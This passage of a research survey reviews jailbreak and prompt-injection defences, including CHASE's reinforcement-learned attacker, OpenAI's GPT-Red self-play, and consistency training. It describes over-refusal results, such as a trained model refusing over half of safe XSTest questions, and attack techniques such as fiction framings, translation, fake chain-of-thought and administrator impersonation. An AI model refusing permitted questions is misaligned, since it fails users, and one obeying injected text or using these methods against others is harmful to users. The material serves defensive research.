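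Activations also reveal a request's meaning only if the model understands the request. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for harmful content on ciphers that Llama 3.1 could not read. The probes scored about 60%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. After the model was fine-tuned to read the ciphers, the probes scored 98.85% without being retrained. Before the fine-tuning, harmful and harmless requests in the same cipher would have looked much alike on any map built from the activations.

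A related method also depends on the model understanding the request. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason before they answer. In many poorly guarded models, a probe detected a strong tendency to refuse during the reasoning, followed by a sharp drop just before the answer. Training on the 1.7% of examples with the largest drops improved safety about as much as training on the full dataset. This method finds requests that a model recognises as harmful but answers anyway. It misses requests whose harm is hidden from the model by a cipher, because the model has no initial tendency to refuse and so there is no drop.

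In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), a probe trained only on plain text was poor at detecting harmful content in unfamiliar ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to its training data improved detection substantially, and adding more families improved it further. A developer who wants protection against changed encodings may therefore gain more from adding a few encoded seeds than from finding a better way to choose among prose disguises.

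## CHASE: training on disguises found by reinforcement learning

The methods described so far all start from examples, lists or rules that people supplied. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacker model harmful requests to reword but no jailbreaks to imitate. The attacker used a score to learn which rewordings worked. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, was then trained to refuse the reworded requests. The trained model also resisted framings produced by other methods, but it did no better against translation, and it refused more than half of a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

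### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different outputs, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer. CHASE uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the program compares each output's reward with those of the others. If output i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

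Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many earlier methods needed a second model to estimate what reward to expect. In GRPO, the group's average takes its place.

Suppose an attacker writes four versions of the request about getting into a cinema without paying, and they receive rewards of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the advantages are roughly −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6. The attacker becomes more likely to write prompts like the fourth.

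The attacker in CHASE is Hermes 4 14B, an open model from Nous Research. It is instructed to write one short prompt that keeps the aim of the original request, but is given no suggestions for how to disguise it. For each of 1,000 harmful requests, the attacker writes eight versions, Llama 3.1 8B answers them, and judges score the answers.

The attacker found fictional scenes, personas, hypothetical questions and academic settings, all of which people had used before. Its instructions included no templates, but Hermes had probably read about jailbreaks in its pretraining text. It was also unlikely to discover encodings, because a rewrite scores well only if it draws a specific and convincing answer, and a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B would seldom give one to a request in cipher.

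### Why CHASE multiplies two scores

The attacker's reward is

R = S × I, with S = (1 − r)(s + c)/2

S is the bypass score, where r is 1 if the target refuses and 0 if it answers, and s and c rate from 0 to 1 how specific and how convincing the answer is. I is the intent score, a judge's estimate from 0 to 1 of how far the answer fulfils the original request.

The second score is there because the easiest way to avoid a refusal is to ask for something harmless. Compare two invented rewrites of the cinema request:

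- The first asks which cinemas sell cheap tickets on Tuesdays. The target answers in full, so S is 1.0, but the answer has little to do with getting in without paying, so I is 0.1.
- The second is the story of the penniless film critic. The target gives a halfhearted answer that covers part of the original request, so S and I are both 0.5.

The reward multiplies the two scores, so a perfect bypass score cannot make up for an intent score near zero. The first rewrite gets 0.10 and the second gets 0.25, so the attacker learns to write stories. If the reward were the average of the two scores, the rewrites would get 0.55 and 0.50, and the attacker would learn to ask about cheap tickets.

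This works only if the intent judge is reliable. Markasserithodi and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings of 100 answers and found a correlation of 0.84. The three raters were authors of the paper, and their agreement with one another was mostly moderate.

### Training the defender in two stages

For the first stage, the researchers gathered about 800 rewrites that Llama had answered and about 800 plain harmful requests that it already refused. They trained Llama on both with GRPO, using six answers per prompt. Answers that complied received a reward of 0, while refusals received between 0.55 and 1, depending on how well they explained the reason for refusing and whether they pointed the user to something safe and useful.

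After this stage the model refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none. GRPO could not get much further because it learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all six answers comply, every reward is 0, so every advantage is also 0. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same failure in other uses of GRPO, where the scores are correct but the model learns nothing from them.

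The problem is worst for the most effective disguises. If a model refuses a certain prompt 1% of the time, the chance that a group of six responses contains at least one refusal is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. If it refuses 10% of the time, the chance is 47%. GRPO therefore probably helped most with prompts that Llama already refused some of the time.

The second stage makes these occasional refusals consistent. The researchers had the partly trained Llama model answer each rewrite several times, at a setting that makes its output more random. They kept the best refusal for each rewrite, and if Llama never refused, they had another model write a refusal. They then fine-tuned Llama on these refusals, along with refusals of undisguised harmful requests and helpful answers to everyday prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions.

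The everyday prompts keep the model from refusing everything, but they do not resemble jailbreaks, as many of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts do. In the training data, an alarming request set in fiction would nearly always have come with a refusal.

### The StrongREJECT score

CHASE's main test uses a measure from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Souly and colleagues had noticed that many papers reported success rates near 100% because their judges counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success. One team had reported 43% success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most answers were vacuous or incoherent.

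To calculate the score, a judge model decides whether a response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5:

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores 5/8, or about 0.63. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Scores from their own judge were 0.01 too high on average, while those from a simple search for refusal phrases were 0.48 too high.

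An average StrongREJECT score reflects both how often a model answers and how good its answers are, so it is not an attack success rate. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the requests got perfect answers and the rest were refused, or that every request got a mediocre answer. The score also falls when a model becomes worse at answering questions, even if it refuses no more often than before.

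### Results on five unseen attacks

Markasserithodi and colleagues took 100 requests from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts, and 100 from JailbreakBench. They disguised these requests with five methods they had not used to generate training data: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, the persuasion techniques from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (PAP), and translation into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani.

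The mean score fell 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. The last column of the table is for a comparison model trained in the same way on prompts from PAIR.

| Attack | Requests | Before training | Trained on CHASE's rewrites | Trained on PAIR's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | BeaverTails | 0.629 | 0.451 | 0.080 |
| PAIR | JailbreakBench | 0.705 | 0.565 | 0.195 |
| TAP | BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.310 | 0.522 |
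| TAP | JailbreakBench | 0.501 | 0.229 | 0.434 |
| AutoDAN | BeaverTails | 0.618 | 0.304 | 0.539 |
| AutoDAN | JailbreakBench | 0.509 | 0.128 | 0.375 |
| PAP | BeaverTails | 0.472 | 0.241 | 0.477 |
| PAP | JailbreakBench | 0.646 | 0.298 | 0.593 |
| Translation | BeaverTails | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| Translation | JailbreakBench | 0.040 | 0.115 | 0.124 |

CHASE's training worked best against AutoDAN, TAP and PAP, whose scores fell by 46% to 75%. Although the three methods construct their prompts differently, they all write framings in ordinary language, so this largely tests the training on new variants of disguises that CHASE's attacker had also found. Some of the test requests may also have been used in training, because one appendix lists JailbreakBench among the sources of the attacker's training requests, though another does not.

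PAIR was harder to stop, probably because it revises its prompt based on the target's replies, whereas CHASE's attacker writes a single prompt. On JailbreakBench, the model refused 11% of PAIR's prompts both before and after training. The fall from 0.705 to 0.565 therefore came entirely from weaker answers, and some of it may be due to a general loss of ability.

In a separate test, the researchers replayed fixed prompts from JailbreakBench's public collection and used the benchmark's own judge. PAIR's prompts, plain requests and machine-optimised strings never succeeded, while handwritten role-play templates succeeded 27.8% of the time. The two tests measure different things, but the contrast between PAIR's results resembles the one between fixed prompts and a fresh search in Rainbow Teaming.

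### The same training with PAIR's prompts

The model trained on PAIR's prompts had the same starting point and went through the same two stages, and its mean score fell by 28.6%. This average overstates the improvement on other attacks, because two of the ten rows in the table use the attack it was trained on. Without those rows, the fall is about 9%, compared with 51% for the model trained on CHASE's rewrites. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* reports a similar weakness in models hardened against PAIR, Crescendo or AutoDAN alone, where other attack families still had success rates of at least 10%.

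The comparison is good evidence that the source of the training prompts matters. It is weaker evidence for the explanation Markasserithodi and colleagues prefer, that an attacker without templates has to discover basic techniques that many kinds of jailbreak share. They also consider a simpler explanation, that any sufficiently varied set of attacks would work as well. Their experiment cannot rule this out, because PAIR's prompts come from a single method. Running the same two stages on WildJailbreak would be a better test.

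There is also some reason to doubt that GRPO produces varied attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it to train an attacker and a defender in alternation, and found that the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings. They suggest this is partly why their defender, based on Qwen2.5 7B, still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of DAN prompts, down from 39%. They tried two techniques for keeping the attacker's word choice varied, but neither fixed the problem, and they propose rewarding new strategies instead.

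### Translation and the limits of low scores

Translation is the only encoding among the five attacks, and training on framings did not clearly help against it. The score fell slightly on BeaverTails, from 0.091 to 0.079, but rose on JailbreakBench from 0.040 to 0.115, where the share of refusals fell from 92% to 77%. The model trained on PAIR's prompts got worse by about the same amount, so the cause is probably something the two training runs shared. Markasserithodi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning slightly weakened the model's safety in other languages.

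They consider the rise unimportant because an average of 0.115 means that the answers contain little a user could act on. But the average is low mainly because most responses are refusals, which score 0. The share of responses that weren't refusals rose from 8% to 23%, so the model had become more willing to answer. These answers averaged about 0.5 both before and after training. They were rated highly for convincingness, but their ratings imply only about 2 out of 5 for specificity, so they were probably thin.

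Scores this low are weak evidence of safety, because a model that reads Hmong badly will rarely give a useful answer in it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tried the same four languages on three other small models in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). Translation succeeded for 96.0% of requests when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase, but for only 2.7% when a judge applied the StrongREJECT criteria. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

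The result still fits mismatched generalisation, since learning to refuse English stories and personas brought no consistent benefit in other languages. A stronger test would use a model fluent in those languages and include harmless questions in them. CHASE's tests include no ciphers.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

The trained model refused none of 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. This test is easy because the model's harmless training examples also came from Alpaca. XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), is harder, with 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and 200 unsafe counterparts with small changes in wording. The model refused 99.0% of the unsafe questions but answered only 44.4% of the safe ones, so the harm gap is about 43 points.

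Markasserithodi and colleagues give no XSTest result for the model before training. *LLM-VA* (2026) reports that the original Llama 3.1 8B refused about 17% of the safe questions. The two set-ups may differ, but CHASE's 55.6% is more than three times as high.

The model answered 96% of questions about public figures' public details and 76% of requests for definitions. It answered only 16% of questions about fictional characters' private details and 8% of questions about alarming acts in a safe setting, usually a game or a story. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that this pattern is useful because most jailbreaks that people write use pretence, so a model that tends to refuse requests involving fiction is harder to jailbreak. They cite Röttger and colleagues, who wrote that refusing unsafe requests in fictional settings may be worthwhile if it eliminates simple jailbreaks.

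The argument has some force where a harmless answer about fiction would also work outside it. But Röttger and colleagues accept only "some amount" of over-refusal, and only if it makes the model significantly safer. They consider it particularly damaging to refuse questions because they contain everyday words with a second, violent meaning, and CHASE's model refused 56% of questions with such words. It also refused 76% of those with figures of speech and 72% of those like the one about the fish, most of which involve no fiction. These refusals look more like a reaction to alarming words, which Röttger and colleagues believe is the usual cause, than distrust of fiction. The handwritten role-play templates also still worked on the model, despite its distrust of fiction.

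Other experiments suggest that much of this drawback is avoidable. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, with and without disguised harmless ones. The ranges in the table cover two ways of choosing the harmful prompts. The harm gap counts every failed attack as a refusal.

| Training data | Attack success | Refusals of disguised harmless prompts | Harm gap |
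|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 66 points |
| Harmful only | 2.1–3.1% | 78.6–83.8% | 14–18 points |
| Harmful and harmless | 5.1–7.9% | 30.0–49.0% | 46–62 points |

The harmless prompts removed much of the over-refusal, but three to five more attacks per hundred succeeded. As Markasserithodi and colleagues say, there is a real trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless prompts, but CHASE is far toward the blocking side. Training on either mixture left the model worse than the original at separating harmful from harmless prompts.

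Bullwinkel and colleagues included harmless questions that resemble harmful ones in the reinforcement learning itself. After training, their models answered between 93.6% and 95.6% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 95.6% before. The success rate of HarmBench requests still fell from 18.8% to between 4.7% and 8.1%. This shows that training with GRPO need not cause heavy over-refusal. It does not show that their method is better overall, because they used a different base model and different attacks.

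CHASE's model also became less capable, and its score on MT-Bench fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Most of the loss was in mathematics, science and the humanities, while coding and extracting information from texts held up well. A distrust of fiction would not explain the loss in mathematics, so the authors' justification does not cover this decline.

### Two more rounds

Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the cycle twice, each time training the attacker against the latest defender and the defender on the attacker's new successes. The mean score over the five attacks fell to 0.162 in the second round and 0.115 in the third, 76.0% below the original model's. Even PAIR became much less effective, with scores of 0.218 on BeaverTails and 0.278 on JailbreakBench. The translation attack's scores hardly changed, and on JailbreakBench it still scored 0.104 after the third round, more than twice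 its score before any training.

CHASE's own attacker got answers on 51% of attempts in the first round and 76% in the third. But its mean StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.22 because the answers became vaguer and less convincing. The researchers conclude that the attacker could no longer get past the defender while keeping the harmful aim. A defender that had simply become worse at answering would produce the same pattern, and they report no XSTest or MT-Bench results for the later rounds, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

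*The Three-Axis Audit Problem* gives a reason to want those results. In its experiments, attack success fell to safe levels within three rounds. The paper then varied the share of harmless training data and tested each model for direct safety, refusal of harmless requests and resistance to other attack families. No share produced a model that passed all three tests, and a developer who ran only two of them could easily have approved a model still vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks.

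## GPT-Red: automated attacks in the training of GPT-5.6

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) described a method similar to CHASE at the scale of a commercial product. OpenAI trained an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent GPT-5 models. It then used the attacker to produce training data for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resists almost every attack GPT-Red sends it through chat. It does worse when the attacks or tasks are harder than those in its training, and it resists multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as its predecessor.

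### Instructions from the wrong source

GPT-Red mainly searches for prompt injections. In an indirect prompt injection, unlike in a jailbreak, the user makes an ordinary request, and a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while carrying it out. For example, a user might ask an AI agent when a film starts, and the cinema's website might contain a line telling AI agents to buy six seats. The agent should ignore the line and report the time. Refusing to help would also be a failure, because the user did nothing wrong.

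In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override instructions from the company that runs the service. For example, a cinema might tell its chatbot never to reveal a discount code, and a customer might claim to be the manager to get it.

Whether either of these is an attack depends on where it came from. "Buy six seats" is a legitimate instruction when the user gives it. OpenAI therefore trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system and developer messages outrank the user's, and text from tools and websites has the least authority. The model has to track where each instruction came from as well as what it means.

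### The earlier work on ChatGPT Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI had used a trained attacker to strengthen the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which can click and type on the user's behalf. The attacker could send a draft prompt injection to a simulator, which returned a full record of the agent's simulated reasoning and actions, and then revise the draft and try again. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from outsiders, so this attacker had an advantage over real attackers.

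In one attack, GPT-Red planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after it retrained the agent.

### How self-play works

In the Atlas work, OpenAI aimed its attacker at one product. It trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders learn at the same time by competing. Each round has six steps:

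1. The program picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send a password to an outside address.
2. It marks the one place where the attacker may write, for example the body of an email or part of a web page. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of that place.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, and revises them.
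4. The attacker submits a final version. If this breaks the scenario's rules, the attacker's reward is zero.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on with its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal. The defenders earn theirs for resisting the attack and finishing the original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both sides.

The rules in step 4 keep the attacks realistic. Someone who plants text on a website can't rewrite the agent's search tool or the user's private settings, but an attacker model would learn to do both if it were rewarded for doing so. Ordinary code and judge models together reject these attempts.

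Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's existing training for useful work, including web research, email and programming. Wallace and colleagues interrupt such a task and give the attacker a place to write. OpenAI can also turn new kinds of work into attack scenarios as it adds them to its training.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker had. With several defenders that had different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one before attacking. To test whether an attacker tailors its attacks to each defender, Wallace and colleagues trained one against nine fixed models and replayed the attacks that worked on one model against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to specific models.

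In a smaller experiment on direct injections, they also trained one defender against an attacker that did not learn, another against an attacker that did not learn but could test its drafts, and a third by self-play. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

Early in training, the attacker used direct commands to ignore previous instructions. It later discovered an attack that OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought, in which the injected text imitates the private reasoning a model writes before it answers. The defender then treats the attacker's plan as its own. Another research group independently found the same weakness.

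### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a range of earlier models, including GPT-5.5. After this training, OpenAI had GPT-Red generate injections and mixed them into the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, and Terra and Luna are cheaper. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red.

Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's indirect attacks by how often each succeeded against a defender. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one collection of tasks from each broad area and every scenario in which an agent works on software.

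Earlier versions of GPT-Red contributed to several models before GPT-5.6. This began with GPT-5.2 according to OpenAI's paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to its announcement, so GPT-5.1 is the safest baseline for judging the whole programme.

### How strong the attacker is

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a test on scenarios from a public competition in indirect prompt injection. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. The 84% figure is the best known, and it measures GPT-Red's success as an attacker rather than the robustness of GPT-5.6, the model it helped to train.

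Part of this gap arises because GPT-Red could practise on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could query the target. GPT-Red, which had trained with this kind of access, did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it also for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. For the price cut, it used made-up message data to pose as a trusted administrator.

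### How well GPT-5.6 resists

The tests of GPT-5.6 differ in how far they depart from its training.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | The particular attacks | 0.05% of attempts on Sol |
| Fake chain-of-thought | The particular attacks | Over 95% on GPT-5.1, under 10% on Sol |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | The scenarios | 3.77% of attempts on Sol |
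| Held-out attacks, tasks and software work | The strength of the attacks or the scenarios | Between 11% and just under 50% |
| People's attacks from the 2025 competition | The authors and the scenarios | None |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | The kind of attack | About the same on Sol as on GPT-5.5 |

**Known attacks.** The 0.05% figure comes from the easiest level of test, since GPT-5.6 had trained on direct injections from the same attacker in similar tasks. The result for fake chain-of-thought is also close to that level. It shows that OpenAI can nearly eliminate a vulnerability once its attacker has found it, which is useful but is little evidence about vulnerabilities nobody has found. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 fails one-sixth as often on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best model did four months earlier. It does not give the two rates, so the fall could be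 from 6% to 1% or from 60% to 10%.

**New scenarios.** TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates for indirect injections of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, so attacks succeeded slightly more often against Sol, the most capable of the three. These rates are averages over all attempts. If each attempt on Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time.

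The held-out attacks, tasks and software work were much harder for GPT-5.6. It resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% at best. This is substantial transfer, particularly to software work, which OpenAI had left out entirely. But GPT-Red wrote these attacks too, and Wallace and colleagues had set the stronger ones aside by success rate, not technique. The training half probably contained weaker versions of the same tricks, so these tests would cover new variants and scenarios but not new families of attack.

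The attacks from the 2025 competition are a better test of new families of attack because people wrote them. None succeeded against GPT-5.6, although the automatic judge mistakenly counted one as a success. However, the attacks were old and had not been adapted to GPT-5.6, and people had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios even against GPT-5.1.

The training made no visible difference against multi-turn jailbreaks, the clearest example of a different family of attacks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol performs about as well as GPT-5.5 against attackers who adapt over a conversation. OpenAI is still revising this test and so treats it as a rough guide. The result is unsurprising, since the attacks OpenAI added to GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections, and GPT-Red had been trained less on jailbreaks. It suggests that training a model to resist instructions from the wrong source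 does little to help it detect harmful requests from its own user.

Wallace and colleagues do not report a separate result for encodings. A few of the direct attacks resemble them, including one that built a forbidden word from character codes and a category that relied on special characters or a change of language. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on that category, but many of the prompts in it exploited unclear rules, which is a different weakness from mismatched generalisation. For jailbreaks, the self-play program rejected any attack that did not look like a plausible user conversation, which would probably have excluded most ciphers.

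### Whether GPT-5.6 lost any ability

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected and that tests for over-refusal showed no problem, but it published no scores for this comparison. The claim is plausible because the defender's reward depends on finishing the task, so an agent that stopped work at the first suspicious sentence would receive little reward, even though it would resist every injection.

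Training against injections could still cause another kind of over-refusal. Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a colleague's email explaining how to fill in a form. A model that has learned to ignore commands in emails might ignore these too. A good test would give the model the same email twice, once with the user's permission to follow its instructions and once without.

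### Results for the GPT-6 models

OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 0.21% of GPT-Red's indirect injections succeed against Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and that 0.01% of its direct injections succeed. The figures in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) imply that 2.87% of indirect injections succeed against GPT-6 Sol, nearly 14 times the rate for Astra.

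The security company Gray Swan provided an outside test with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions, in which agents write software, use tools or operate a computer. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The estimate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, which was tested with safeguards switched on.

Astra's failure rate was about 18 times lower than Sol's against OpenAI's own attacker but only about three times lower against Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI's test counts single attempts and Gray Swan's counts groups of 15, but this explains little of the difference. Converting Gray Swan's figures to single attempts, assuming the attempts are independent, still gives an improvement of only about three and a half times. OpenAI's internal test therefore probably overstates how much safer Astra is against attacks from elsewhere, though a threefold improvement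 against those attacks is still real progress.

Unlike GPT-5.6, Astra also improved on jailbreaks. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused most of these. It also did better than earlier models against multi-turn attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. These results are the best evidence in the GPT-Red programme that attack training helps against unfamiliar attacks. However, Astra differs from GPT-5.6 in many other ways, so the attack training may explain only part of the improvement.

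### An attacker who adapts to the finished model

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a finished defence can often break it, even when it did well in its developers' own tests. The GPT-Red paper, which Nasr also co-wrote, gives this problem as a reason to train an attacker instead of relying on a fixed collection of attacks.

GPT-Red only partly addresses the objection. It adapts during a test by querying GPT-5.6 and revising its attack. But OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red never trained against the model that had learned from its attacks.

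In their self-play experiments, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of an attacker and a defender at different stages of training. The early attackers did poorly, and the later ones were better at breaking nearly every copy of the defender. So a successor to GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more often than GPT-Red did. This problem affects OpenAI's result less than Rainbow Teaming's test on fixed prompts, because GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the test. But the 0.05% is still not an estimate of what a newly trained attacker could achieve.

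GPT-Red has continued to find new kinds of attack. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read one of these injections wrote it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against such attacks.

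OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". It uses GPT-Red alongside human testers, monitoring and other safeguards. Most of its robustness tests leave these safeguards out, so an attacker who fools the model in a test might still fail against the product. Atlas, for example, asks the user to confirm certain important actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email. In the cinema example, the line about the back row might fool the agent, but the user would still have a chance to say no.

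Some of these safeguards do not depend on the model's judgment. GPT-Red fooled the vending machine's agent by posing as an administrator. If ordinary software had checked the sender's account before allowing a price change, the price would have stayed the same even if the agent believed the message.

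## Consistency training and deliberative alignment: responding to meaning, not form

Training on generated attacks protects a model best against attacks like those in the training data, and this was true even of GPT-5.6. Two other approaches depend less on finding every disguise. Consistency training teaches a model to treat a disguised request as it already treats the plain version. Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the developer's safety policy and trains it to reason about the policy before answering. Deliberative alignment is more likely to handle a new encoding, because the model can decode the request and then judge the decoded text. But recent studies have found that this process can fail at several points.

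### Reusing the model's own refusal

A model that answers the story of the penniless film critic may well refuse when the user asks plainly how to get into a cinema without paying. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used that refusal as training data. Let x be the plain request and x′ the disguised one. Before training, the model responds to x, and the researchers save its response y. They then fine-tune the model to give the same response to x′ by minimising

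L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the saved response. The loss is low when the model, given the critic's story, would write the refusal it gave to the plain question.

This method's full name is bias-augmented consistency training, because Chua and colleagues first used it against biases such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. "Output matching" describes it more plainly.

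Output matching differs from ordinary safety fine-tuning only in where the responses come from. Developers often reuse responses that people or older models wrote, and Irpan and colleagues point out two problems with this. The developer may have changed its rules about what to refuse since the responses were written, or the older model may have been less capable, so that the new one learns from worse responses. Fresh responses from the model itself avoid both problems, but people still have to choose the requests and the disguises.

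### Matching activations instead of words

The second version, activation consistency training, ignores the response and compares what happens inside the model as it reads the two prompts. It minimises

L = mean over t and l of ‖hₜₗ(x′) − h⁰ₜₗ(x)‖²

Here hₜₗ(x′) is the model's activation at token t and layer l on the disguised prompt, and h⁰ₜₗ(x) is the corresponding activation of the original model, before consistency training, on the plain prompt. The loss is zero when the two are identical.

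To check that this could work, Irpan and colleagues first copied activations directly. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They then overwrote the model's activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model avoided the wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

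Training on every token made the model's behaviour unstable, so the comparison covered only the ending that the two prompts share. If the critic's story comes first and the plain question last, the shared ending is the question, and the model learns to read it as if there had been no story. If the story continues after the question, the shared ending may be little more than the marker that ends every prompt. The same would be true of a request in Morse code, which has almost no text in common with the plain version. Activation matching is therefore poorly suited to encodings, but output matching works with any pair of prompts.

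### Fewer jailbreaks, but more refusals

For the jailbreak experiment, Irpan and colleagues disguised HarmBench requests by using role-play, adding text before or after them, and hiding them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, leaving 830 to 1,330 pairs per model.

They measured attack success on disguised requests from ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and on jailbreak attempts from WildGuardTest. They measured over-refusal on 86 questions from XSTest and 105 disguised harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. The table gives the results in percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off.

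| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | WildGuardTest attacks that succeeded | XSTest questions refused | Disguised harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Output matching | 2.9 | 8.4 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| Activation matching | 52.2 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's responses | 11.2 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 3.5 | 8.1 | 16.3 | 36.2 |

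Output matching stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model refused more than a quarter of the disguised harmless prompts. One reason is that the training pairs contained only requests the model should refuse. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would reduce over-refusal, as it did with WildJailbreak. They also chose the settings that gave the best balance on other test sets, and some milder settings caused fewer refusals.

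Neither output matching nor ordinary fine-tuning on an older model's responses is clearly better. On Gemini, fine-tuning on the older responses gave weaker protection than output matching but caused much less over-refusal. A rough harm gap, calculated from the WildGuardTest attacks and the disguised harmless prompts, rises from 51 points before training to 65 with output matching and 74 with the older responses. The two sets of prompts are not matched, and 105 harmless prompts are too few for an exact comparison. On Gemma 3 27B, output matching has the larger gap, at 71 points compared with 53 for the older responses.

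On MMLU, the models trained on older responses scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower at all three sizes tested. Fresh responses therefore have some advantage, but the experiment does not show that they make a model more robust. Convenience may be the better reason to use them, since a developer who changes the refusal policy can regenerate the responses instead of rewriting a dataset.

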